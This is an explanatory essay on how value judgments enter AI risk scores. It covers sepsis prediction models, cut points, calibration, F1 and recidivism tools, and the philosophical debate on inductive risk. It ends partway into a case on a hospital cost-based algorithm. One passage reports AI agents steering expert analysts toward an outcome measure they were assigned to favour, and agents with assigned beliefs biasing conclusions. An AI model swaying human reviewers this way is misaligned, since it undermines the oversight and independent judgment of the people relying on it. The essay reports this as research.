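# Hidden value judgments in the risk scores of AI decision aids

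## How a risk score is made and where value judgments enter

A risk score is a number or category that represents the estimated chance of an outcome, such as a patient dying within a month or a defendant being arrested again before trial. Hospitals, courts, child welfare agencies and online platforms use risk scores in decision aids, systems that inform a person's decision without formally making it. Some scores come from a points table that a nurse can add up on paper, and others come from machine learning models with hundreds of inputs. Either way, the decision-maker usually sees only a single number or the words "high risk".

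A risk score for infection is partly a measurement. It draws on facts, such as how often past patients with a given pulse and blood count turned out to have an infection. But somebody also had to decide what counts as an infection, which information the model may use, how to penalise its mistakes during training, how to display the result and when to raise the alarm. Some of those decisions are value judgments, meaning judgments about what is good, bad, fair or worth its drawbacks. Evidence alone cannot settle them.

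A hypothetical hospital wants an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Its developers train a model on the records of past patients and have it score every current patient every 15 minutes. When a score is high enough, a warning appears on a clinician's screen. The Epic Sepsis Model, part of the records software that the American company Epic sells, works similarly. Outside researchers have tested it often enough to provide real figures for most of these steps.

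### The target and the features

The target is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, often a stand-in for what people care about. For sepsis, there are several definitions to choose from. They pick out different patients, as *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019) explains, and specialists who review the same cases often disagree about the diagnosis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three established definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits in one American health system. The definition most common in research found sepsis in 2.9% of visits, the one behind federal surveillance in 2.0%, and the one behind hospital quality reporting in 1.2%. None of the three is wrong, but their criteria differ. The research definition is broad among patients with a suspected infection, while the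 surveillance definition requires sustained antibiotic treatment as well as organ dysfunction. A hospital that chooses one of them for its alert is therefore also choosing which patients it most wants to avoid missing.

The target also includes when the condition is counted as starting. The developers of Epic's first model counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. A model with that target is trained to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it.

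Past treatment can also distort a risk score. Suppose doctors at the invented hospital gave some patients early antibiotics on a hunch, and those patients never developed sepsis. The model would then learn to give similar patients low risk scores. The hospital wanted to know the chance of sepsis without treatment, but the model estimates the chance under its doctors' past practice. One remedy is to train only on untreated patients, which works if they resemble treated patients with the same recorded information.

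Developers increasingly use language models for this work, and the models often fail to account for how past decisions affected the recorded outcomes. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write risk models for data with this problem. Without guidance, the six older models never corrected for it in the child welfare and healthcare tasks, while the five newer ones did so in 23% of child welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses. When the prompt spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure, the rate reached 99–100%. Human review may not reliably correct a model's choices. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic experiment in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour. Agents can also bias an analysis themselves. In *The Agentic Garden of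 Forking Paths* (2026), agents with opposing assigned beliefs often drew opposing conclusions from the same data and question.

The next step is choosing the features, the pieces of information about a case that the model uses to predict the target. Adding a feature can make a model look better while making it less useful. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), from the University of Michigan, describes a study of the scores that Epic's first sepsis model gave to 77,000 adult patients. Researchers calculated the chance that a patient with sepsis had scored higher than a patient without it, which would be 50% if the scores were random. The figure was 87% for scores from the whole hospital stay, 62% for scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% for scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model had probably been relying on tests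 and drugs that doctors ordered because they already suspected sepsis. Epic's second version does much better on this point. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports 82% to 92% at four health systems, and 80% to 90% for scores from before the first sign of clinical suspicion.

Other features raise questions of fairness that accuracy tests can't settle. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, so a score that leaves out sex overstates women's risk, as Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. Including sex removes that error but gives a man and a woman with the same record different scores. Wisconsin has chosen to include it, using separate tools for men and women.

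### The training objective and the display

Training adjusts a model to make a total penalty as small as possible. The developers choose the penalty. A common one is the squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. Another is the number of wrong classifications. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) describes a third approach, which assigns a cost to each kind of mistake and picks the label with the lowest expected cost.

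*Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, a philosophical paper on models that sort cases into two classes, argues that the data never fix a single best model, so modellers have to make social value judgments when they decide how heavily to penalize errors. (Inductive risk is the risk of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one.) Models that report probabilities can partly avoid this. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) shows that if a model can represent the true pattern and data are plentiful, suitable training methods arrive at the true probabilities however errors are penalized. Nobody then has to weigh the errors until it is time to set a cut point. Most models in use are simplifications, though, and their estimates do depend on the penalty, which determines which patients the model fits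 well and which it fits badly. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) describes a practical version of this problem, in which a model that is right on average still leads to poor decisions because it is imprecise just around the point where the decision changes.

Someone must decide how to show the number that the finished model produces. Dutta and colleagues note that a score of 60 on Epic's scale of 0 to 100 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis, although the scores look like percentages. The scale also varies between hospitals. Wong and colleagues had to set the alert at a score of 14 in one health system and 37 in another to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

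Many tools report groups such as "low" and "high" instead of a number. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) object that this discards information. Everyone within a group looks alike, and nearly identical patients on either side of a cutoff may get different treatment. They accept groups for emergencies, where nobody has time to deliberate.

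The reported accuracy also depends on whether one counts hospital stays or individual predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied the second Epic model over 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. When they took the highest relevant score from each stay, a stay with sepsis outscored one without it 86% of the time, and there were six false alerts for every true one. When they judged each prediction separately, a prediction followed by sepsis within eight hours outscored one that was not 62% of the time, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Silencing the alarm for eight hours after each alert, as many hospitals do to spare their staff, lowered the 62% to 53%.

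### Calibration and AUC

Suppose that the invented hospital avoids these traps, displays honest probabilities, and tests its model on 1,000 patients.

| Estimated risk | Patients | With sepsis | Without sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 5 | 495 |
| 5% | 300 | 15 | 285 |
| 20% | 150 | 30 | 120 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 80 | 920 |

The model is calibrated because exactly 20% of the 150 patients with an estimate of 20% had sepsis, and the estimates in the other rows also match the observed rates. Calibration is desirable but easy to achieve. Giving all 1,000 patients an estimate of 8% would also be calibrated, but it wouldn't help distinguish patients at higher risk from those at lower risk. Calibrated scores can also be used to hide discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to lend less to minority applicants and therefore estimates risk from neighbourhood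 alone, ignoring income and credit history. If applicants of all groups default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still reject creditworthy applicants who live in neighbourhoods with high default rates.

AUC measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, and the percentages from Michigan and Boston express this chance. Suppose two patients with sepsis have scores of 60% and 5%, and two without it have scores of 20% and 1%. There are four ways to pair a patient with sepsis and one without, and the patient with sepsis ranks higher in all but one (5% against 20%), so the AUC is 0.75. Over all 73,600 such pairs in the table, with ties counting half, it is 0.86. Halving every estimate would leave the AUC at 0.86 but ruin the calibration. AUC also gives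 weights to errors, because it averages over all possible cut points. These weights are easy to overlook because nobody has to choose a cut point.

### The cut point

The cut point is the score at which the label or the recommended action changes. A false positive is an alert for a patient who does not have sepsis, and a false negative is a case that the alert misses. With a cut point of 10%, the invented hospital alerts for the 200 patients in the bottom two rows of the table. It catches 60 cases, misses 20 and raises 140 false alarms. The false positive rate is 140 out of the 920 patients without sepsis, or 15%, and the false negative rate is 20 out of the 80 with it, or 25%. The share of alerts that are false is a separate measure, 140 out of 200, or 70%. With a cut point of 50%, the hospital alerts for only 50 patients. False alarms drop to 20, a false positive rate of 2%, and missed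 cases rise to 50, a false negative rate of 63%.

Nothing in the table shows which cut point is better. To answer that, one has to compare the harm of a false alarm with the harm of a miss. Call these costs C_FP and C_FN, and assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. For a patient whose probability of sepsis is p:

- an alert has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because it is a mistake only if the patient does not have sepsis;
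- silence has an expected cost of p × C_FN, because it is a mistake only if the patient does.

The alert is the better choice when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP. Rearranged, the rule is to act when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The cut point depends only on how bad a false negative is relative to a false positive. If a false negative is nine times as bad, the cut point is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If the two are equally bad, it is 1/2, or 50%.

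The rule also works in reverse, so a cut point shows how many false alarms are being treated as equal to one miss. If 1,000 patients each have a risk of exactly 10%, alerting for all of them produces 900 false alarms, and alerting for none produces 100 misses. Someone who sets the cut point at 10% treats these two results as equally bad, so one miss counts as much as nine false alarms. If the risk and the cut point are both 50%, the comparison is 500 false alarms against 500 misses, so one miss counts as much as one false alarm.

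If each false alarm counts as 1 and each miss as 9, the weighted error total for the mixed group in the table is 140 + 180 = 320 at the 10% cut point and 20 + 450 = 470 at the 50% cut point, so the 10% cut point is better. If both errors count as 1, the totals for the same patients and model are 160 and 70, so the 50% cut point is better.

In practice, correct decisions cause harm too, since treatment hurts even those who need it. Wynants and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is cancerous. They measure harm as the percentage of women who die or suffer severe illness, and put it at 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a treated one and 5 for an unnecessary operation. Treating a cancer instead of missing it therefore reduces harm by 95 − 15 = 80 percentage points, which is 16 times the harm of an unnecessary operation, and the cut point is 5/(5 + 80),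 about 6%.

Few cut points in use come with such a calculation. Dominitz and Manski trace the rule to medical papers by Pauker and Kassirer from 1975 and 1980, and find that later practice has mostly ignored it. American guidelines recommend preventive treatment for women whose five-year risk of breast cancer exceeds 1.7%, but Dominitz and Manski found no stated reason for that number, or for applying it regardless of a woman's age and other illnesses. *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?* similarly criticizes a fixed 3% threshold for referring patients with possible cancer, because the harms of investigation and the benefits of treatment differ from one cancer to another.

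Using one cut point for everyone can do serious harm. Dominitz and Manski simulated a planner who treats four groups of people for whom errors do very different amounts of harm, and measured the worst-case loss compared with ideal decisions. The loss was 0.28 for a planner who knew every probability exactly but used one cut point for all four groups, and 0.20 for a planner who had no data and chose the better treatment for each group in advance.

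The rule also rests on the unstated assumption that acting helps. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triage Score* that two defendants with the same risk of rearrest if released may respond differently to cash bail. Bail might prevent a crime in one case, make no difference in another and backfire in a third, and a score that describes only what happens without intervention cannot distinguish these cases.

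Some institutions set the cut point openly. At one hospital programme, described in *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, developers show the clinical team how many alerts each of several cut points would produce and how many cases it would catch, and the team chooses. The Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial score that dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges, is calculated the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction has its own framework for turning scores into recommendations. Imai and colleagues describe these frameworks as incorporating local values.

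### Why "unweighted" is rarely neutral

Developers who would rather not judge how harmful each error is often use an unweighted design, which states no weights for the outcomes or errors it trades off. Such a design still has implicit weights, because minimising the total number of errors gives each error a weight of one. Wynants and colleagues say it is rarely appropriate to assume that both kinds of error are equally harmful. Their ovarian cancer model made the fewest errors at a cut point of 31%, which missed 12 out of 100 cancers and sent 15 out of 100 women without cancer for needless treatment. A cut point of 6% missed 2 and sent 39. Preferring the 31% cut point therefore requires a judgment about how bad a missed cancer is compared with needless treatment. Much machine learning software defaults to a cut point of 50%, which Dominitz and Manski consider a convention that is well justified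 only when both errors are equally harmful and the model is correct.

Developers can also set weights unintentionally while preparing the data. When an outcome is rare, they often routinely duplicate the rare cases until both outcomes are equally common. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) show that, in training a classifier, the frequency of each outcome and the weight given to getting it wrong enter the calculation only as a product, so multiplying the cases has the same effect as multiplying the weight. If the invented hospital copies its 80 sepsis cases until they match the 920 others, it makes a miss count 11.5 times as much as a false alarm and moves the cut point from 50% to 8%, without anyone having discussed either number.

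The target carries weights in the same way. In the trial that Imai and colleagues ran in Utah, the outcome "new criminal activity" is 1 if the defendant was arrested or cited for any offence that can carry jail time, and 0 otherwise. A petty theft and a killing both count as 1, though the trial also recorded violent offences separately. A model with this target scores someone likely to commit several small offences higher than someone with a modest chance of committing a terrible one. Policing also affects the outcome, since black and white Americans who commit the same minor drug offence face different chances of arrest, according to Corbett-Davies and Goel. They note that some developers predict only violent offences for this reason, which reduces the distortion but gives every non-violent offence a weight of zero.

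Equal weights may sometimes be right. If a hospital has thought about it and concluded that a false alarm is as bad as a missed case, 50% is the correct cut point. But the term "unweighted" lets people adopt that position without noticing.

### A test for hidden value judgments

A choice in building a model contains a hidden value judgment if the evidence leaves reasonable alternatives open, the choice changes how people are treated, and someone looking at the output cannot tell that the choice was made. Not every choice is a value judgment, and calling them all political would make the idea useless.

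The definition of sepsis meets all three conditions. Experts defend several definitions, more than twice as many patients count as cases under the widest as under the narrowest, and the clinician sees only a score. By contrast, training on treated patients as if nobody had treated them is an error once the hospital has said that it wants the risk without intervention, and the remedy is better statistics.

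The choice of unit for costs clearly fails the test. Developers might enter a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 9, or as 100 and 900. Multiplying every cost by the same positive number leaves the optimal decisions unchanged, according to teaching slides from LMU, a university in Munich. The same patients get the same alerts, so the choice affects nothing of value.

A cost ratio can also be a value judgment without being hidden. The documentation of scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library, includes an example with German credit data in which accepting a bad borrower costs five times as much as rejecting a good one. Someone who has been turned down for a loan might well disagree with that ratio, but they can see it and challenge it.

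## Can an estimate of probability be free of values?

Philosophers of science have argued since the middle of the twentieth century about whether estimating a probability can be separated from making value judgments. If it can, statisticians could estimate a patient's chance of sepsis from the evidence and leave all the value judgments to hospitals, which would decide how high a chance justifies an alert.

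The dispute is about the value-free ideal, the view that moral, social and political values should play no part in judging what the evidence supports. Its defenders agree that values guide which questions scientists study and how people use the answers. They also allow "epistemic" values such as accuracy, simplicity and consistency, which they believe lead towards the truth. They claim only that the ideal is achievable in principle, so examples of biased scientists do not refute them.

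Dressel's *Inductive risk* splits the value-free ideal into a descriptive claim, that scientists can keep moral and political values out of their reasoning, and a normative claim, that they should. There are two main reasons to accept the normative claim. The first is that scientists whose values shape their findings impose those values on everyone who relies on the findings. The second is that hopes and fears are not evidence, so a patient is no more likely to have sepsis because hospital staff are afraid of missing it.

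An argument against the ideal of value-free probability estimates might show that values must enter an estimate, that they do so in practice, or only that they enter when someone compares the estimate with a threshold. Defenders of the ideal can accept the third conclusion without changing their position.

### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that even a perfect scientist has to make value judgments. Scientists, he said, accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. The risk of such a mistake is called inductive risk. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson adapts one of Rudner's examples, in which engineers should demand much more certainty that buckles are sound if they are for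 seat belts than if they are for trouser belts.

Rudner's "strong enough" is a cut point. Suppose that passing a bad batch of seat-belt buckles is 999 times as harmful as scrapping a good one. By the rule that set the hospital's cut point, the engineers should pass the batch only if the chance that it is sound exceeds 99.9%. If the ratio for trouser belts is four to one, the chance need only exceed 80%. Rudner is right about anyone who has to give a verdict, and the label "high risk" is a verdict. So far, though, his argument shows only that the cut point depends on values, not that the probability itself does.

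In his 1956 reply, Richard Jeffrey argued that scientists should report the probability of a hypothesis rather than accept or reject it. Koray Karaca recounts his example in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*. A doctor is deciding whether to give a child a polio vaccine, and a vet is deciding whether to give the same vaccine to a monkey. Both need to know whether it is free of active virus, but a mistake would be much worse for the child, so no single verdict suits both decisions. If scientists report the probability, the doctor and the vet can weigh the consequences for themselves. Given a 99% probability that the vaccine is free of active virus, the vet might use it and the doctor might refuse, even though they agree on the facts.

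Jeffrey may have been less committed to this view than his followers are. Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* cites a rereading by Harvard and Winsberg, who note that Jeffrey's firm point was that accepting hypotheses is not a scientist's business. He wrote that we "seem to have been driven to" the view that scientists only report probabilities.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that someone who reports a probability of p accepts the hypothesis that p is the right degree of confidence, and this hypothesis can also be wrong, with consequences. If a hospital issues alerts for risks above 10% and a statistician reports a patient's risk as 8% instead of 12%, the patient gets no alert. The statistician also had to decide when to stop checking and settle on 8%.

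Jeffrey's defenders answer that a probability only reflects how far the evidence supports a claim, so the statistician has not accepted anything. MacGillivray, in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, adds that uncertainty about a probability can be averaged into a single probability. Suppose two equally credible models put a patient's chance of sepsis at 6% and 18%, which average 12%. If a miss does 9 units of harm and a false alarm does 1, the expected harm of not alerting is 0.54 under the first model and 1.62 under the second, which average 1.08. The expected harm of alerting is 0.94 or 0.82, which average 0.88. Using 12% directly gives the same two averages, because expected harm changes linearly with the probability. The hospital can therefore act without first accepting that 12% is the true figure.

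This stops Rudner's regress for someone who already knows how credible each model is, but real statisticians have to work that out. The philosopher Daniel Steel objects that they must accept data, background knowledge and a type of probability distribution before they can calculate any probability. Johnson wonders whether a computer could come closer than a person to the ideal reasoner Jeffrey's defenders have in mind, but also cites the worry that heavy computation lets early modelling decisions compound.

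Steel's objection shows that nobody gets a probability without accepting something, but not that moral values have to settle what to accept. A statistician may prefer 8% because the evidence supports it best, regardless of what happens to the patient afterwards. Sterkenburg borrows a distinction from the philosopher Zina Ward between a choice affecting things that people value and values being the reason for the choice. Almost anything with practical consequences affects things that people value, so this can't count against the value-free ideal.

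### Levi on epistemic values and Douglas on authority

Isaac Levi defended a different position in 1960. According to Ratti and Russo's summary in *Science and Values*, he held that science involves value judgments, but that only epistemic values should play a role in them. On this view, a modeller may prefer one assumption to another because it is simpler or fits better with established knowledge, but not because it would lead to more alerts.

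Epistemic values conflict. A simpler model may be less accurate, and there is no agreed way to weigh simplicity against accuracy. MacGillivray, who defends the ideal, concedes that scientists and philosophers disagree about how much each value matters and even about which values count as epistemic. He answers that this shows only that scientists must use judgment, which need not be moral or political. That reply is fair, and it leaves Levi's position defensible as an account of what scientists could do in principle.

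Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument in 2000 and widened it. She argued that scientists run inductive risks when they choose methods, characterise data and interpret results, as well as when they accept a final hypothesis. In one of her examples, researchers studying whether an air pollutant is toxic have to choose a level of statistical significance. A lax level risks needless alarm and regulation, while a strict one risks leaving people exposed to a poison.

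Douglas also argues that because people act on what scientists tell them, scientists share everyone's duty not to be reckless or negligent, which includes thinking about the foreseeable results of being wrong. Johnson believes this applies at least as strongly to machine learning, since one program can affect more people than any individual scientist can, and cites evidence that risk scores sway judges' rulings.

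This is a persuasive case that the people who build risk scores should care about errors, but it is less clear what they should do about them. They could test the model harder or state its uncertainty more plainly. They could also adjust the estimates to allow for the harm errors cause, but that can be a mistake. Suppose a modeller who fears missed cases doubles every low estimate, while the hospital, for the same reason, has already set its cut point at 10%. Alerts now go off for patients whose real risk is 5%. By the cut point rule, this treats a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, when the hospital had decided on nine. The modeller and the hospital have each added a margin against missed cases, and nobody at the hospital can see the modeller's.

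### Karaca and Biddle on machine learning

Philosophers had mostly discussed inductive risk in accepting a finished theory or model. Karaca applies it to building one. His main example is a bank that trains a model to accept or reject loan applications. Rejecting a good borrower is the worse mistake if the bank cares most about growth, while lending to a bad one is worse if it cares most about security. The same records produce different models depending on how the bank weighs these mistakes. Karaca contrasts this with models of subatomic particles, whose makers try to account for a phenomenon that does not depend on how anyone will use the model.

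The conclusion holds for a model that outputs only "accept" or "reject", because training such a model includes setting its cut point. That requires a value judgment, even if the judgment is to count both kinds of mistake equally. Karaca mentions in a footnote that classifiers can also report probabilities, and for these the argument is weaker. Dominitz and Manski showed that weighing the errors can then wait until someone sets the cut point, unless the model is too simple or there is too little data.

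Karaca also meets Jeffrey halfway. He holds that measuring how well a finished model fits test data is purely epistemic, since the model's predictions either match the recorded outcomes or they don't, and that values return when users ask whether the fit is good enough for their purpose. He puts the choice of performance measure on the epistemic side as well, which is harder to accept. One measure he discusses for rare outcomes is the F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of cases caught. It can be written as

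F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of cases caught, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. The invented hospital's table gives these results:

| Cut point | Cases caught | False alarms | Misses | F1 | Errors if a miss counts 9 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 140 | 20 | 0.43 | 320 |
| 50% | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0.46 | 470 |

The 50% cut point has the higher, and therefore better, F1 score, but a hospital that considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm should choose 10%. The F1 formula gives false alarms and misses the same weight in its denominator. Anyone who judges a model by F1 has therefore taken a position on how bad each error is, perhaps without noticing.

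*On Predicting Recidivism* (Biddle, 2020) examines the whole process of building tools that predict reoffending, and argues that these tools are value-laden in much the same way as human decisions, because developers have to make trade-offs that reflect values. Sterkenburg lists the stages at which Biddle finds these trade-offs: framing the problem, choosing data, balancing accuracy against explainability, choosing a conception of fairness, choosing the outputs, and deciding how much to disclose. With Rebecca Kukla, Biddle also proposed the broader term "epistemic risk" for the risk of error at any point in producing knowledge.

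It is hard to dispute that values enter at these stages, but many of the stages concern what a tool is for or how people will use it, and Jeffrey could have agreed that values matter there. Explainability is a harder case for him. A developer who picks a simpler model so that judges can understand it may be accepting worse estimates for the sake of fair procedure. That can be a good choice, but it changes the probabilities themselves, before anyone has set a cut point.

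### Johnson's two arguments

Johnson argues that even a superhuman engineer, free of commercial pressure and personal bias, could not build a value-free algorithm. There are two arguments for this, and either could hold even if the other failed.

The argument from inductive risk follows Rudner and Douglas. A program that detects human shapes might be acceptable at 75% accuracy if it switches on office lights, but it should be nearly perfect if it keeps a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians. Someone therefore has to consider the harm of mistakes before calling the program accurate enough. Like the buckle example, this one concerns a standard for use. The engineers could measure the 75% accuracy without knowing what the program was for.

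The other argument is against the distinction between epistemic and social values, which Levi and most defenders of the ideal rely on. Johnson takes it from the philosopher Helen Longino and finds two versions in her work. In the first, the distinction fails because people's epistemic values depend on their social values. Scientists usually count agreement with accepted theories in a theory's favour. Feminist critics who think accepted theories have made women invisible have reason to prefer novelty, and Longino argues that preferring agreement also serves the social position of people content with things as they are.

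In the second version, an epistemic value such as simplicity takes on the values of the society in which people apply it. Johnson's example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. About 20 years later, it emerged that women had been taking nearly twice as much as they should, and many still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. Johnson argues that treating all patients as one kind was simple, but in a society that treats men as the standard case, it meant using men as the model for everyone.

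Developers face many similar choices in machine learning. They might choose a model with a fixed, simple form because simplicity is a virtue, or a more flexible one because people differ. Johnson says that a developer asked to defend the choice will end up talking about what the program is for and where people will use it, which are partly social matters.

The Ambien case illustrates how social assumptions enter research, but it is weaker evidence that they must. The assumption that one dose suited both sexes was false, and data on how women metabolise the drug showed this. A perfect scientist who cared only about the truth would have had good reason to check.

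In a December 2025 preprint replying to Johnson, Sterkenburg argues that values need not settle what the data leave open. Any learning method needs assumptions that go beyond its data, but an assumption may simply be a belief about the world. For example, a chemist who knows that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form can examine a few samples of a salt and draw a conclusion about all of them. The chemist may have no ultimate justification for such a belief, for the reasons David Hume gave in his discussion of induction, but moral values would not provide one either.

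Sterkenburg's view is still close to Johnson's on practice. Turning beliefs about a subject into a working algorithm takes practical compromises as well as evidence, and Sterkenburg thinks some value judgments are inevitable in that step. They disagree mostly about why values come in. Johnson's reason is that evidence can never settle a conclusion by itself, whereas Sterkenburg's is that real algorithms are imperfect versions of methods that have good epistemic reasons behind them.

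Johnson also considers whether defenders of the ideal could restrict it to a single step, updating probabilities on a fixed body of evidence. The maker of COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, describes the score as an assessment that practitioners then interpret and act on. A judge might use the same score to refuse bail or to decide who gets help to stay out of trouble, so the inductive risk would seem to belong to the judge's decision. Johnson leaves open whether a computer could do the updating without values, but argues that defenders would gain little if it could. Most machine learning programs go on to classify people, which the restricted ideal does not cover, and the argument about epistemic and social values would still apply to the methods that produce the probabilities.

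The first of these points has less force for a decision aid that only reports a percentage. The restriction to fixed evidence weakens the defenders' case more. Somebody has to choose the definition of sepsis, the patients and the features before a sepsis model can update any probability, and the restriction treats those choices as given.

### MacGillivray and his critics

MacGillivray, a risk researcher at Cardiff University, gives the fullest defence of value-free estimates in these debates. He argues that Rudner's followers wrongly picture a scientist who must declare a chemical safe or unsafe. Some laws once required such verdicts. The Delaney Clause in the United States, for example, barred any food additive found to cause cancer. It became untenable as chemists discovered that food contains many more carcinogens than expected, of very different strengths. Modern risk assessors mostly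 estimate how large a risk is, and officials compare the available responses.

MacGillivray's best argument is that nobody can weigh an error without knowing what people will do with the estimate. A town at risk of flooding might build levees, move residents away or improve its evacuation plans, and overestimating the risk would be much worse in some of these cases than in others. An analyst who wanted to adjust the estimate for the consequences of error would need a separate estimate for each response. People also use estimates in places and for purposes that the analysts never foresaw. The argument applies to risk scores too, since the same sepsis score could prompt a second look by a nurse or a course of strong antibiotics, which call for different allowances for error.

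MacGillivray wants analysts to run several plausible models instead of choosing one debatable assumption. They would show how the results change and pass the whole range to a formal decision analysis in which the values are explicit. He asks what authority scientists have to put their own values in the estimate. But he says it would be "ludicrous" to hold that values play no part in deciding which risks to study, how to frame them or which responses to consider.

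Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, reply that this defeats only a narrow version of the argument. MacGillivray wants estimates to be both informative and reliable, but these aims conflict. "Between 6% and 18%" is more likely to be right than "12%", but less useful to a hospital with a cut point of 10%. No formula determines how much precision to give up for reliability. Running several models does not remove the problem, since someone still has to decide which models to include, how many, and which data count as evidence.

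They also deny that giving up the ideal means rule by scientists. The values in an estimate could be the public's, and there are proposals for how modellers might learn them. Douglas's duty covers only foreseeable consequences, but formal decision analysis also has trouble with unforeseeable ones.

Hicks and colleagues are right that choices remain however formal the method. They also claim that an analyst who makes a trade-off is appealing to a set of values, "or at least aligning themselves with" one. But alignment alone proves little against the value-free ideal. An analyst who includes two models because both fit the data well may have had no moral reason for doing so, even if the choice happens to suit people who want more alerts. The analyst's motive may not matter for the patient, who has an interest in knowing about any other choice that the evidence allowed and that would have produced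 an alert.

### What inductive risk does and does not refute

Dressel tests the argument on Rudner's own ground by imagining a perfect scientist who knows all the available evidence, reasons without bias and puts the advancement of science first. This scientist has to decide whether to use a certain model, and should do so if the chance that it leads to true results is greater than

t = L / (L + G).

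Here L is how much worse it is to use the model than not to use it if the model is wrong, and G is how much better it is to use the model than not to use it if the model is right. The formula has the same form as the hospital's cut point. Because of inductive risk, every uncertain modelling decision therefore contains a small cut point, and the main question is which gains and losses go into L and G.

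Dressel gives scientific benefits a weight of T and all other benefits a weight of 1 − T. A value-free scientist sets T to 1 and counts only scientific gains and losses, such as whether the model opens up new lines of research. The logic of inductive risk doesn't rule this out, so the descriptive claim still holds. One could object that setting T to 1 is a value judgment, because it assumes that ignoring the consequences for other people is acceptable. Dressel replies that this assumption only restates the value-free ideal, since any rule implies that people may follow it.

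The normative claim is harder to defend. When two options are equally good for science, a scientist could toss a coin or choose the option that is better for everyone else, and Dressel thinks tossing the coin would be wrong. Exact ties may be rare, but rough ones are not, since evidence seldom justifies saying 38% instead of 37% or 39%. The two sepsis models that put a patient's risk at 6% and 18% are roughly tied if the evidence supports them equally and neither has other scientific advantages. When one option is clearly better for science, Dressel holds that a perfect scientist must choose it, though real scientists may have reason not to.

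Reporting both figures, as MacGillivray would, avoids some ties. That works when the reader has time to think about a range. An automatic alert needs a single number, so its developers must average the models or pick one.

Breaking a tie in this way need not be wishful thinking, because in Dressel's scheme the probability that a model leads to true results remains a factual matter, and values affect only whether to use the model. It also need not impose the scientist's values on other people, if those values are uncontroversial or the people affected had a say in them. Dressel thinks openness after the fact is a weaker protection, because outsiders can rarely work out what a study would have found with a different model.

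### Choosing the question and biasing the answer

Dressel also considers the objection that the probability itself depends on values. The chance that a climate model correctly predicts "impacts" depends on what counts as an impact, and therefore on what people think is worth protecting. Dressel accepts this but denies that it refutes the ideal, because once people have settled what counts, the scientist can estimate the chance without any further value judgment.

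Choosing what a risk score predicts can also involve a value judgment. A hospital may choose the widest definition of sepsis because it is afraid of missing patients, and the score can still be accurate under that definition. The modeller who doubled the low estimates produced numbers that are wrong under every definition. Better data can expose that kind of bias, but it can't show that a hospital chose the wrong definition.

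Sterkenburg treats the choice of outputs and of the training penalty as part of stating the problem, but admits that stating the problem is hard to separate from solving it in real algorithms. For example, developers use the penalty to specify what they want from the model, but if the model is too simple to fit everyone, the penalty also determines which people get accurate estimates.

Even if Jeffrey is completely right, a risk score can still be hard to interpret. The doctor and vet in Jeffrey's example both knew that the probability was about whether the vaccine contained active virus. But a clinician who sees "sepsis risk: 12%" may not know which definition of sepsis the number uses, or whether it describes the patient's chances with or without treatment.

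## A US hospital algorithm that measured need by past spending

Many American hospitals offer extra help to patients with several serious illnesses, such as a dedicated nurse and more appointments with a primary care doctor. These "high-risk care management" programmes are expensive, so hospitals use risk scores to decide who should get a place. One widely used score came from Impact Pro, a product of Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. Hospitals treated the score as a measure of how much care a patient would need, but it was designed to predict how much that care would cost.

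In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (*Science*, 2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined the score at a large academic hospital. They had the algorithm's inputs, outputs and target, which companies rarely let outsiders see. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. A score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for the programme, and one above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it.

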